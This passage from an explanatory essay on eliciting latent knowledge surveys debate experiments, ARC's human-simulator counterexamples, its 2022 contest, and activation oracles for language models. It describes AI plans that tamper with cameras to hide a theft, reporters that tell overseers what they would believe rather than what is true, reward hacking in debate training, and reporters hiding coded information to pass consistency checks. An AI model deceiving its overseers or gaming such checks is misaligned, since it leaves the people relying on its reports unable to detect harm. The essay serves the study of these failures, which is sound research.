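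Debate's advantage also shrinks as the gap in ability widens. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues tested in 2025 how well weaker systems can oversee stronger ones in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

Other researchers have used debate to train models rather than to help judges, which is closer to how a developer would produce labels for a reporter. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution to a problem, another criticizes it, the first replies, and a judge gives the verdict. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on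 an AI judge's feedback. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

The earlier experiments were closer to the ELK problem in that some of their judges could not see all of the relevant text. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a long text when the judges lacked full access to it. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive further improved the judges' accuracy. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that without such a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

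A hidden text resembles a latent state in that the debaters can consult it and the judge cannot see it. But the text is in a language the judge can read, so a debater can point to a passage without translating it. Someone would have to establish what a predictor's activations mean before a debater could use them this way.

None of these experiments tested misleading observations. The judges evaluated claims about science, medicine, mathematics or a text, and nobody had arranged the evidence to make a false answer look true. A closer test would show judges measurements that an AI had falsified and let debaters inspect the model that predicted them. Roger and colleagues' tampering datasets, which come with correct labels, could supply the test cases.

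## Whether enough idealization would make a simulator honest

Every improvement to the simulated human has removed some wrong answers and left others. The same argument explains why the others remain:

1. The reporter infers its answer from the plan and the observations.
2. It does so with a model that lacks something the predictor knows.
3. Some plans hide a theft by means of exactly that.
4. A search for plans that look good tends to find those plans.

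Extra sensors add observations, and longer reasoning lets the human infer more from the same model. Lessons and AI assistants narrow the gap between the human's model and the predictor's. If any of these claims were false, a simulator might be safe to rely on.

### What the simulated human can see

The simulator has only the plan and the video to answer a question about the room, but the predictor has not seen the room either. In the version Christiano and colleagues describe in an appendix, the predictor draws a latent state from a probability distribution that depends only on the early footage and the plan, and another part of the network turns that state into a forecast of the later footage. The latent state therefore contains no evidence about tonight's vault that the simulator lacks. The predictor does better because of what it learned from earlier recordings.

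This would change if the predictor had evidence that the labelers lacked. Suppose it also received seismograph readings that the labelers never saw, and these revealed drilling under the pedestal. A simulator that understood vaults as well as the predictor could still miss the theft. The developer could fix this by showing the simulated human the readings too.

The simulated human could also see the predictor's own computation, as AI assistants might. *ELK Thought Dump*, a post that relates the problem to ideas in philosophy, considers a reporter that answers a question about *X* with

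Pr_H(*X* | *t*),

where *t* is the complete record of the predictor's computation, including its inputs, and Pr_H is the probability that a human would reach by perfect inference. The post gives an argument in favor of this reporter. If people had good reasons to trust some other reporter more, perfect inference would uncover those reasons, and the idealized human would take that reporter's advice. If no amount of human thought could show that the other reporter was better, people would never have grounds to rely on it. The post also calls the proposal "a bit absurd", because it amounts to asking people to look at the predictor and see what they can figure out.

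Showing people the predictor's computation does not close the gap in knowledge, because they might learn little from it. Like an action sequence that works through an unknown mechanism, a pattern of activations doesn't change their estimate unless they have probabilities that link it to thefts, and the predictor may use concepts they have never met. *ELK Thought Dump* concludes that anyone who had these probabilities would already have solved the problem of translating between the predictor's concepts and their own.

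### A simulator that knows what the predictor knows

An example adapted from Christiano and colleagues shows what happens without that gap. A plan includes an innocent-looking action, such as the repeated memory reading of case D, which can help to corrupt the camera. Given this action, the predictor expects covert tampering with a probability of 49%, real protection of the diamond with 1%, and a visible theft with 50%. (In the original, tampering and protection are independent events. Treating them as alternatives simplifies the arithmetic.)

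If a human does not understand the action, they give tampering and protection a probability of 1% each. When the video looks normal, they consider the two explanations equally likely. The table shows the probability each reporter gives to tampering.

| What happens | Predictor's probability | Direct translator | Simulator with the predictor's knowledge | Simulator with the human model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
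| Covert tampering, normal video | 49% | 100% | 98% | 50% |
| Real protection, normal video | 1% | 0% | 98% | 50% |
| Visible theft | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all videos | | 49% | 49% | 25% |

The simulator with the predictor's knowledge cannot tell the first two rows apart, because the videos are the same. It gives tampering 49 chances in 50, or 98%. Half of all videos look normal, so its answers average 49%, the same as the translator's. This is an instance of the law of total probability:

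Σ_w Pr(*w* | *v*, *a*) · Pr(tampering | *v*, *a*, *w*) = Pr(tampering | *v*, *a*).

The equation holds when both factors on the left come from the same model. The ordinary human simulator takes the first factor from the predictor and the second from the human, which gives 50% × 50% = 25%. The failure therefore comes from the gap in knowledge between the two, not from simulation itself.

Partial knowledge of this action helps in proportion to how much the human knows. If the human learned enough to rate tampering four times as likely as protection, the simulator would answer 80% after a normal video and 40% on average. But someone who knew far more than the predictor about everything except this action would still answer 50%.

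People could notice that something is wrong without learning what it is. The human in the example thinks a normal-looking video has a 2% chance, while the predictor's forecast is 50%. From this gap, the human can infer that the action helps either to protect the diamond or to hide a theft, but not which.

The direct translator does not need the human to learn anything. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that knows viruses cause flu, talking to people who blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should tell these people that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern they call miasma. If someone had instead poisoned the guests one by one, people might still infer miasma, but the AI should say there was none. Christiano and colleagues would not use this as a test case, since "miasma" is too vague for an answer to be clearly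 wrong. But it shows how a truthful reporter can serve people whose theory is poor, whereas an idealized simulator would first have to give them a better one.

### From a gap in knowledge to a missing diamond

A gap in knowledge does no harm unless a plan can exploit it. The predictor might know a great deal that people don't about how dust settles on the lens, without any sequence of actions that could use this knowledge to carry out a theft. If a vault had only ten on/off switches, the owner could try all 1,024 settings and open the vault after each. A hundred switches have about 10³⁰ settings, too many to rule out a harmful one by trial. The third claim is therefore doubtful for simple systems and more plausible for the complicated ones that interest ARC. Christiano and colleagues study the worst case, so they only need the claim to be possible.

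Training also limits what the predictor knows, since it doesn't reward learning about a trick that never affects any recording. The direct translator would miss a theft that relied on such a trick too, so the case would not be a counterexample. The dangerous tricks are those that affect the predicted footage, such as a camera hack that hides an empty pedestal.

Searching for plans makes covert tampering much more common. Christiano and colleagues point out that once a moving picture replaces the real scene, the camera could show almost anything. It would show people going about their normal business only if someone had made the picture with great care. A plan that corrupted the camera by accident would probably produce static. But a search that rewards good-looking videos favors plans that fake a normal scene, even if nobody designed the search to deceive.

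The outcome also depends on how strongly the search selects for high ratings. Suppose people rate predicted videos from 0 to 10. A real defense gets 8, because the robber reaches the door before the alarm stops him, and a replayed picture of a quiet night gets 10. If there are a thousand real defenses for every replay that the reporter fails to recognize, a system that picks at random among plans rated 8 or higher chooses a replay about once in a thousand times, while one that picks the highest-rated plan always chooses a replay.

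If a better simulator recognized 99% of the replays, the system that chooses at random would become about a hundred times safer, but the system that chooses the highest-rated plan would still choose a replay as long as one went unrecognized. Choosing less aggressively would therefore weaken the fourth claim, though it would not help where real defenses are rarer than unrecognized fakes. Christiano and colleagues list milder forms of optimization among the topics they leave aside.

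### What full idealization requires

To answer 98%, the simulated human needs the predictor's probabilities for what the human calls "tampering". The predictor may have no single variable for this, only activations that together represent it. Someone would have to find out which activations these are, which means finding the correspondence that the direct translator uses. The alternative is to rediscover in human terms everything the predictor learned, which may take too much work. The reporter would also have to contain this knowledge, because it cannot simulate the conclusions of a person who knows things it cannot work out.

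The simulator would also need unlimited inference, because working back from a video to its causes can take too much computation even with the right model. Suppose the simulator has all the relevant knowledge but finds the tampering explanation only half the time, and otherwise answers 50%, as the human would. Its average answer in the example then falls from 49% to 37%.

*ELK Thought Dump* notes that an interpreter with unlimited inference, who could work out every consequence of a plan, would report some that the predictor never worked out. ELK requires reporting only what the predictor knows, and the post gives no way to specify how much reasoning to allow. The extra true answers would do no harm, but producing them might take a lot of resources.

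Whether the fully idealized simulator would then count as honest depends partly on what it means to know something. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a person knows a statement if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. In the table, the simulator gives the same 98% whether or not the tampering happened, so it seems to fail this test. The translator distinguishes the two cases, but only within a latent state that the predictor has drawn at random, and it does not know which case will happen in the real vault.

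*ELK Thought Dump* interprets Nozick's "would" in terms of conditional probability rather than intervention. Suppose the predictor has seen someone push over the first domino in a chain and expects the last one to fall. If someone reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, since its information would be the same. Interpreting "would" in terms of such interventions implies that the predictor never knew the domino would fall, which seems wrong. The post's test is instead how closely a reporter's answers match the facts in the cases that arise. If the predictor's probabilities are right, tampering has taken place in 98% of the cases where the idealized simulator gives it a probability of 98%. Given only the plan and the video, no reporter could do better.

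### Truth as what ideal inquirers would accept

Some philosophers have defined truth in a way that would make a fully idealized simulator honest. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1878 that the true opinion is the one that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. Hilary Putnam defended a related view in 1981, that a true statement is one it would be rational to accept under ideal conditions for investigating it, though he later abandoned the view.

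One objection is that some facts leave no evidence. If a guard put either one or two spoonfuls of sugar in his tea one night long ago, and no trace remains, there seems to be a fact about how many he used that no investigation could recover. Peirce answered that we have no right to assume that investigation could never settle a meaningful question. ARC's tiny machines, which could fake the result of almost any experiment, are a harder case. Investigators who arrived after the theft might never discover that the diamond was gone, but the predictor could still know, because it saw the plan.

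The other objection, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy, is that bringing in ideal inquirers can change the facts. "Nobody ever investigates under ideal conditions" may well be true, but ideal inquirers would reject it, since their own investigation would make it false. A reporter has the same problem with a robber who enters only when no guard is in the room. If it simulates what a guard in the room would see, it will answer that the diamond is safe, even when the robber has stolen it from the real, unguarded vault. ARC's hypothetical sensors fail in this way when the AI would have tampered with any sensor that existed. The reporter could instead simulate what the guard would conclude about the unguarded vault, but then someone has to tell the guard what happened there.

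The rival view, that a belief is true if it corresponds to the world as a map corresponds to a territory, doesn't provide a usable test either. According to *ELK Thought Dump*, checking the correspondence directly would require knowing all the physical facts. The post describes a limited agent, Alice, who can judge Bob's beliefs only by comparing them with her own. People who judge a reporter's answers are in Alice's position.

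A correspondence that fits the labels is also easy to find. *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* argues that a reporter can learn an interpretation of the predictor's net that makes the labelers' answers "true", whether or not they match reality. Suppose the predictor's state has ten on/off variables, and so 1,024 possible values, and the labels settle whether the diamond is in the room for 500 of them. The remaining 524 allow 2⁵²⁴ interpretations that agree with every label. The post says this problem would remain even with a guarantee against human simulators. It concludes that ELK amounts to automating either science or the study of how networks work internally, and favors the latter.

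### Where simulated wiser people are wanted

A prediction of what a wiser person would say may be exactly what developers want when the question is about values. ARC's version of ELK covers questions such as whether the diamond is in the room. It does not cover how good a plan's consequences would be, and judging the far future might require concepts that nobody has yet. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues propose to answer such questions through indirect normativity, which means defining a goal by a procedure for working out what is good. Their rough procedure is as follows:

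1. A person considers the people to whom they could hand over the decision. These are usually versions of themselves a day later, such as the one who exists if the AI locks the door tonight and the one who exists if it does not.
2. The person picks the one they trust most, judging only by what happened during that day. Someone who was fed and safe is a better choice than someone who missed a meal.
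3. The AI predicts whom that delegate would pick, whom the next one would pick, and so on for many steps.
4. The AI takes the action that the last delegate would like best.

The AI has to understand that the later delegates will want to be safe and to have resources and options when they decide how to use them, but it doesn't need to predict their opinions in detail. The procedure assumes that people are basically reasonable and that keeping them safe is relatively easy.

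This scheme uses the simulated person's judgment as its standard, so the gap between what people would believe and what is true does not arise in the same way as it does for the diamond. The delegates also become wiser through changes that their earlier selves approve. Small mistakes could still accumulate. If each day's choice had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of a failure would be 31% within a year and 97% within ten. Christiano and colleagues consider this kind of risk essentially inevitable, because people already take it when they decide how to live from day to day.

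The procedure depends on honest answers to questions of fact. What looks like a healthy person in a predicted video may be an actor, an automaton, a moving picture, or someone whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. Nobody can choose a delegate sensibly without knowing which. If a human simulator answered these questions, the search could favor a future in which a fake delegate looked healthy and wise, and that fake would choose the next delegate.

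Honest answers about facts would not be enough. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement that leads its viewer, five years later, to devote his time to making paperclips. The viewer would see nothing wrong at any point, and answers to the narrow questions that ELK covers would not reveal the manipulation. They tentatively suggest considering all the advertisements that looked equally acceptable to him beforehand. If nearly all of them lead to a later self who thinks the paperclip plan is bad, the AI should give little weight to the later self who approves of it.

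Averaging of this kind can also go wrong. For example, people might stay sane over the long run only in the air they are adapted to, and slowly lose their judgment in most other mixtures of gases. Averaging over many mixtures would then make the deranged conclusions count as correct. Christiano and colleagues would add a presumption in favor of conditions close to those people have always lived in, and they say much more work is needed to tell whether the approach is viable.

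## Whether training would favor a better simulator over direct translation

When an operator with a hidden trick or a judge with AI assistants writes the labels, a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer no longer fits them. Any simulator that does fit has to contain more knowledge and do more inference, while the direct translator's task stays the same: it looks up what the predictor has inferred. Better labels might therefore lead to an honest reporter, even though some simulator always matches them, provided that training favors the reporter that needs less computation.

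The Alignment Research Center accepts that a simulator of people with many rounds of AI help might be too slow or too complex to compete. But someone would have to show why it is complex, and why that complexity matters for predicting the labels. Christiano and colleagues set up the comparison by assuming that the labels contain no errors and adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the answers + *λ* × penalty,

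where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The translator and the best simulator have the same loss on the answers, so training prefers whichever has the smaller penalty.

Let *J*(*n*) be the *n*th in a series of increasingly careful judges whose answers eventually converge on the truth. Several entrants in ARC's 2022 contest hoped that a reporter trained on the first *N* judges would extrapolate to the truth. ARC replies that the reporter may instead learn to simulate some later judge *J*(*M*), who still misses some tampering, if that takes less computation than translating. Marking each label with its *n* would penalize this reporter for failing to reproduce the earlier judges' mistakes. But a reporter trained on the marked labels would probably learn how the labels for each *n* were produced. If a label were marked with an *n* that no real judge had, the likeliest explanation for it might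 be an accident.

### Penalizing complexity

A penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, seems at first to favor the translator. The simulator has to contain the whole human model, including how robbers, doors and cameras affect one another, while the translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor. A developer can widen this gap by training a reporter to answer a single question, because the simulator still needs most of the human model to answer it well. Even one trustworthy single-question reporter would be useful, since the developer could require a general reporter to agree with it.

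Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a very large predictor. The length of the simulator's description depends on the human model, but the translator's description can grow with the predictor. If the predictor reasons in terms of low-level physics and the question is how many people are in the room, the translator has to specify which arrangements of particles count as a person. Every level between the two (solid objects, molecules, atoms, fields) may make the translator's description longer. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is not very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. But other mismatches could have the same effect, and existing networks already look complicated enough for translation to be complex.

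In their Game of Life example, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object that people recognize. The simulator stores the rules people use, such as that one object moves diagonally at a certain speed. For larger objects, the rules are hardly longer, but the translator must still specify every cell of each pattern.

An example with invented numbers shows where better labels help. Suppose there are five objects and each pattern takes one bit per cell of the square that contains it. An ordinary person's rules take 10,000 bits, and those of the best-informed person, who has studied with AI assistants, take a million.

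| Square containing each object | Direct translator | Simulator of an ordinary person | Simulator of the best-informed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 cells | 45 bits | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 100 × 100 cells | 50,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 1,000 × 1,000 cells | 5,000,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

With squares of 100 × 100 cells, the simulator of an ordinary person is the shortest reporter that fits labels written by ordinary people. If the best-informed people write the labels, that simulator gets some of them wrong, and the translator is twenty times shorter than the simulator that fits. With squares of 1,000 × 1,000 cells, a simulator that fits is shorter than the translator whoever writes the labels. Better labels raise the size at which simulation becomes shorter than translation from about 45 cells on a side to about 450, but in the worst case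 the patterns can be larger than that.

The simulator may also need fewer resources than this count suggests. The predictor needs a good model of human behavior to forecast footage with people in it, and a reporter trained together with the predictor could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable under joint training. Their counterexample does not depend on reuse, because a developer who prevented it could still end up with a reporter that has its own model of people.

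### Penalizing computation

A limit on the reporter's running time seems to favor the translator too, since the simulator has to run inference over the human model to answer any question. But this argument again weakens when the predictor is large. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the translator has to look at one in a thousand, each answer takes ten billion steps. In the Game of Life, the translator compares every cell of a pattern, while the simulator uses only the number of live cells in large blocks. Christiano and colleagues assume that these blocks get larger as the objects people recognize get larger.

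However, best-effort inference takes more computation as the questions get harder, while the translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done. If an operator hides a theft by combining ten software holes and the predictor recognizes the hack by a shortcut, a translator that needs ten billion steps is about 1,700 times faster than a simulator that tries all 17 trillion combinations.

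A dataset that favored honesty would have to consist of cases like this one, which are not easy to specify. Translation must also be the easiest way for the reporter to save time. A simulator might instead learn to recognize the signs of the ten-hole hack and keep simulating a person in every other respect. Christiano and colleagues still find this approach much more promising than their earlier ones. They cannot rule out that a clever dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage, and they leave the question to further research.

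### Penalizing late stages of the predictor's work

The predictor computes its forecast of the footage last, so a reporter that needs the forecast looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing the reporter for relying on late results. In their detailed version, the reporter receives the early footage, the plan and the random numbers from which the predictor generated its latent state. It must recompute anything else it uses, and the developer penalizes the time this takes.

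Suppose the predictor simulates an hour in the vault, using one unit of computation per simulated minute. In minute 10 a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and in minute 50 the screen rips. After 10 units, the direct translator can report that the diamond is gone. The naive simulator needs all 60 units to find out whether a person watching the footage would notice anything.

But a reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it has an argument that settles its answer. An honest reporter would stop when it knew whether the diamond would be there, while a dishonest one could stop and answer "yes" when it knew that people would *believe* the diamond was there. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a skilled robber hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. If the hack comes in minute 5 and the theft in minute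 10, the dishonest reporter needs half as much time as the honest one.

If operators stage such hacks and label them "no", the reporter can stop its simulation once it knows what a better-informed person would believe. This counterexample assumes that the predictor sometimes computes what people will believe before it computes what is true. It also assumes that the predictor is so large that looking for a reason to stop takes less computation than continuing the simulation. The first assumption is easy to accept, because a thief who wants to remain undetected has good reason to tamper with the camera first.

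The reporter that stops early is in some ways better than an ordinary simulator. When it finds no shortcut, it may have to work out where the diamond is, so it may contain a direct translator along with its bad heuristics. For such reporters, Christiano and colleagues propose learning the translator and the heuristics together, then removing the heuristics.

### Checks on consistency

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. If it finds the diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, changing the meaning of those variables makes its answers nonsense. The simulator works with any predictor that stores the footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. They would estimate how many predictors a reporter works with by searching for simpler ones with which it still gives plausible answers.

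A simulator can pass this test by memorizing a description of the real predictor. Before each answer, it makes a random spot check and answers nonsensically if the predictor does not match the description. This works only if the description is short. The Game of Life has a huge number of cells but only three rules, which the simulator could easily memorize. A realistic predictor must also encode what rooms and people are usually like, which takes much longer to describe. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the method work, but they do not consider the question completely settled.

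Other checks compare a reporter's answers about different inputs. Suppose two runs have almost the same actions and footage, but the tampering is visible in only one. A human simulator reports tampering only in that run, which should make the developer suspicious.

Statistical patterns in its answers can also reveal a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues give an example where a suspicious action makes tampering 49% likely, and they treat tampering and real protection of the diamond as independent. The human simulator reports each about 25% of the time, but reports both together only 0.5% of the time, when independence would give about 6%. This is because a person who sees a normal video needs only one explanation for it, so either explanation makes the other seem less likely. The direct translator's answers do not have this artificial negative correlation.

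A more careful simulator could start from the human's answers, look for correlations that would reveal that it is simulating, and adjust its answers to remove them. To know which way to adjust, it has to find out whether people expect normal-looking footage too often or too rarely after a given action. Running the predictor on many inputs would show this, but would take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human model has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*, the simulator could run the intermediate model a million times with one 500,000th of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

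This counterexample assumes that a strategy for cheating exists and that it takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues think the first assumption is likely, because people need a preference for simple theories, as well as consistency, to work out what is true. They call the argument as a whole very far from watertight and think that some consistency check might well give the translator a large advantage. A result from complexity theory encourages them. Someone who questions two provers separately can check far more claims than someone who questions one, because neither prover knows what the other was asked and their answers still have to match.

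### The 2022 contest

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for ELK and received 197. It awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. A proposal won a prize if it overcame every counterexample ARC had already listed. The awards therefore give a rough idea of how much more a breaker had to assume to defeat each proposal, though ARC says its standards were not fully consistent. The arguments below assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating, as with the largest objects in the Game of Life table.

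**Rewarding varied answers.** The human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, so one could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. But a simulator can use that state as a source of random numbers. If a person watching the video would consider tampering and protection equally likely, the reporter picks one at random and describes it in detail. Its answers then vary between states with the same footage, but the variation does not depend on whether anyone stole the diamond. The labelers in ARC's training data are confident, so the random choice almost never contradicts a label. This counterexample needs no further assumption, and the best proposals of this kind received honorable mentions.

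A penalty on reporters whose activations help a second model predict human behavior fails against the scrambled, or obfuscated, simulator mentioned earlier. Many researchers think it plausible that a program can be scrambled so that others can run it but cannot adapt it for another use, and ARC says that much weaker scrambling would defeat the contest proposals. Scrambling takes some extra resources, but the simulator still needs fewer than the translator if the gap between them is large. ARC's point is that nothing in the penalty would favor the translator over the scrambled simulator, though one can reasonably doubt that gradient descent would find a scrambled program.

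**Rewarding usefulness to another AI.** Random answers are of little use, so many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations. The reporter can then hide information in its wording, or in its answers to questions on which people are unsure. ARC considers such a hidden channel essentially always available. Proposals that restricted the wording and required consistent answers were harder to defeat. The reporter would have to encode information by choosing between complete, coherent stories that differ on facts the evidence leaves open, such as events on the dark side of the moon. A developer can avoid questions about the moon, but once tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many facts about the vault open. ARC was unsure whether a reporter could encode information this way efficiently, so it counted the idea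 as a substantive further assumption and gave prizes.

Another prize went to a proposal based on continuity. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator switches from "no" to "yes". The table gives ARC's counterexamples to this and four other prize-winning approaches.

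| Approach | How a dishonest reporter can still win | What ARC has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Require similar answers for similar states of the predictor | Its answers jump no more often than the translator's do | Similar states can represent very different worlds, as when the predictor stores sentences and adds the word "not" |
| Let the reporter see only a few of the predictor's activations | It chooses those that settle what people will believe | In some cases fewer activations settle people's beliefs than settle the truth |
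| Compress the predictor's state so that it answers questions but does not reveal the footage | The compressed state stores the conclusions people would draw | There is a cheap way to approximate the ideal compression |
| Use the reporter to change a fact in the predictor's state, rerun the predictor and check the new answers | It writes a coded message in the state and answers as the message instructs | The predictor does not store each fact in a fixed place |
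| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | It translates the old ways of predicting and simulates people for a new one | Predictors acquire some new ways of predicting without useful intermediate steps |

The last approach resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest because becoming dishonest would take a larger change. ARC expects the reporter to translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest.

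Some entrants also suggested training several reporters and selecting those that agree. According to ARC, this helps only if some of them are already translators. As a practical measure, Christiano and colleagues instead recommend training many reporters with different penalties and data, and rejecting a plan if *any* of them reports tampering. A simulator is unlikely to report tampering that people would not suspect, so a lone alarm deserves attention. One good reporter would then be enough, but the method fails if the developer trains the reporters to raise alarms or simply to differ from one another.

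### From reporters to explanations

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. The approach he and his colleagues were most excited about was to examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. By common sense, a diamond in the room at minute 10 is probably still there at minute 11. The translator's answers may follow this rule because the predictor has a variable for each of the two facts and a strong link between them. The simulator's answers follow it because they are chosen to seem plausible to a person. If a simulator adjusted its answers to pass consistency checks, they would follow the rule because of its predictions about the checks. A penalty could distinguish these cases, but they had no precise definition of a "reason".

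ARC has mostly worked on this problem since 2022. In a post that November on mechanistic anomaly detection, it proposed a way to catch tampering without a reporter. The developer finds an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in trusted cases, then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast in a new case. If the camera will replay an old picture, the explanation no longer accounts for the forecast, and the developer rejects the plan. This doesn't require translating the predictor's concepts, so the choice between a translator and a simulator does not arise. But an innocent plan that works in a new way could also raise an alarm, and the method needs a mathematical account of explanations that are weaker than proofs. ARC calls these heuristic arguments, and much of its later research is about how to define and find them, including to estimate the probability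 of rare, harmful outputs.

### Reporters for language models

Other researchers have meanwhile trained reporters for real language models. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives the activations in place of some of the words in its prompt, followed by a question in ordinary language. It learned from about a million examples of three kinds of task:

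- answering questions about hidden instructions that the other model had been following
- answering yes/no questions about a text that model had read
- predicting up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) before or after a passage

A careful reader of the full text could do well on most of these tasks, so an oracle that reconstructed the text and reasoned about it would also do well in training, much as a human simulator would on ARC's easy cases.

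Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on information that was not in the text. They used 20 versions of the model Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, where a model followed a concealed instruction, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models with such extra training. For each test, the researchers wrote two questions and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation data.

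*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examines whether methods that describe a model's activations in words report what is in those activations. On a standard test with questions such as which currency a country uses, a trained verbalizer averaged 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the same model also scored 0.64 when it saw only the text and the question. For Ministral 8B, the text-only version did better, with 0.68 against 0.61. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answering from the reconstruction matched the verbalizer on most question types. The test therefore cannot distinguish a reporter that reads the model's knowledge from one that reads the input and answers from its own knowledge.

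They then trained target models on invented people, whose biographies the verbalizer had never seen. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin with Llama.

| Facts about the invented people | Text only | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the people's names | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| The same countries, shuffled among the people | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Invented people with invented countries | 0.00 | 0.00 |

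When the facts were shuffled, the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. It apparently recovered the name and answered from its own associations, much as a human simulator recovers the footage and answers from its model of the human.

In a further test, Li and colleagues taught the verbalizer the invented facts. Its average score over six kinds of question was 0.24 when reading a model that had also learned the facts and 0.27 when reading one that had not. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would score at least 0.1. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and verbalizers with narrower training than Karvonen and colleagues' oracles. Broader training seems to help, since training on all three tasks gave the best results in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test in *Activation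 Oracles*.

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, does not need labeled answers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes training one model to turn an activation into a description and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description. The pair is rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original. This closely resembles the contest proposal to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI guess the predictor's activations, and ARC's objection about hidden information applies here too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the right activation could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the conversion to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good, and simple linear probes classified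 the same activations more accurately.

Models that have learned to hint at a secret word provide a better test of whether these descriptions depend on the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to such copies of their target models without training the verbalizers further. Given the same text for three copies of one model, the verbalizer gave three different answers, which a method that only reconstructs the text could not do. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between the activations of such a copy and those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of the copies. Their method was better at detecting harmful training than a baseline without access to the model's internals, but it did not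 beat the best existing methods for comparing models.

A person who read only the shared text could not have named the three words, so these results count against the simplest kind of simulator. But a secret word is easy to translate, because the verbalizer already has the word and only needs to recognize it. The verbalizer in Li and colleagues' study scored zero on invented countries, for which it had no words. ARC's counterexamples concern an even harder case, in which people have a word such as "diamond" but specifying what corresponds to that word in the predictor takes more bits than simulating the person answering the question.
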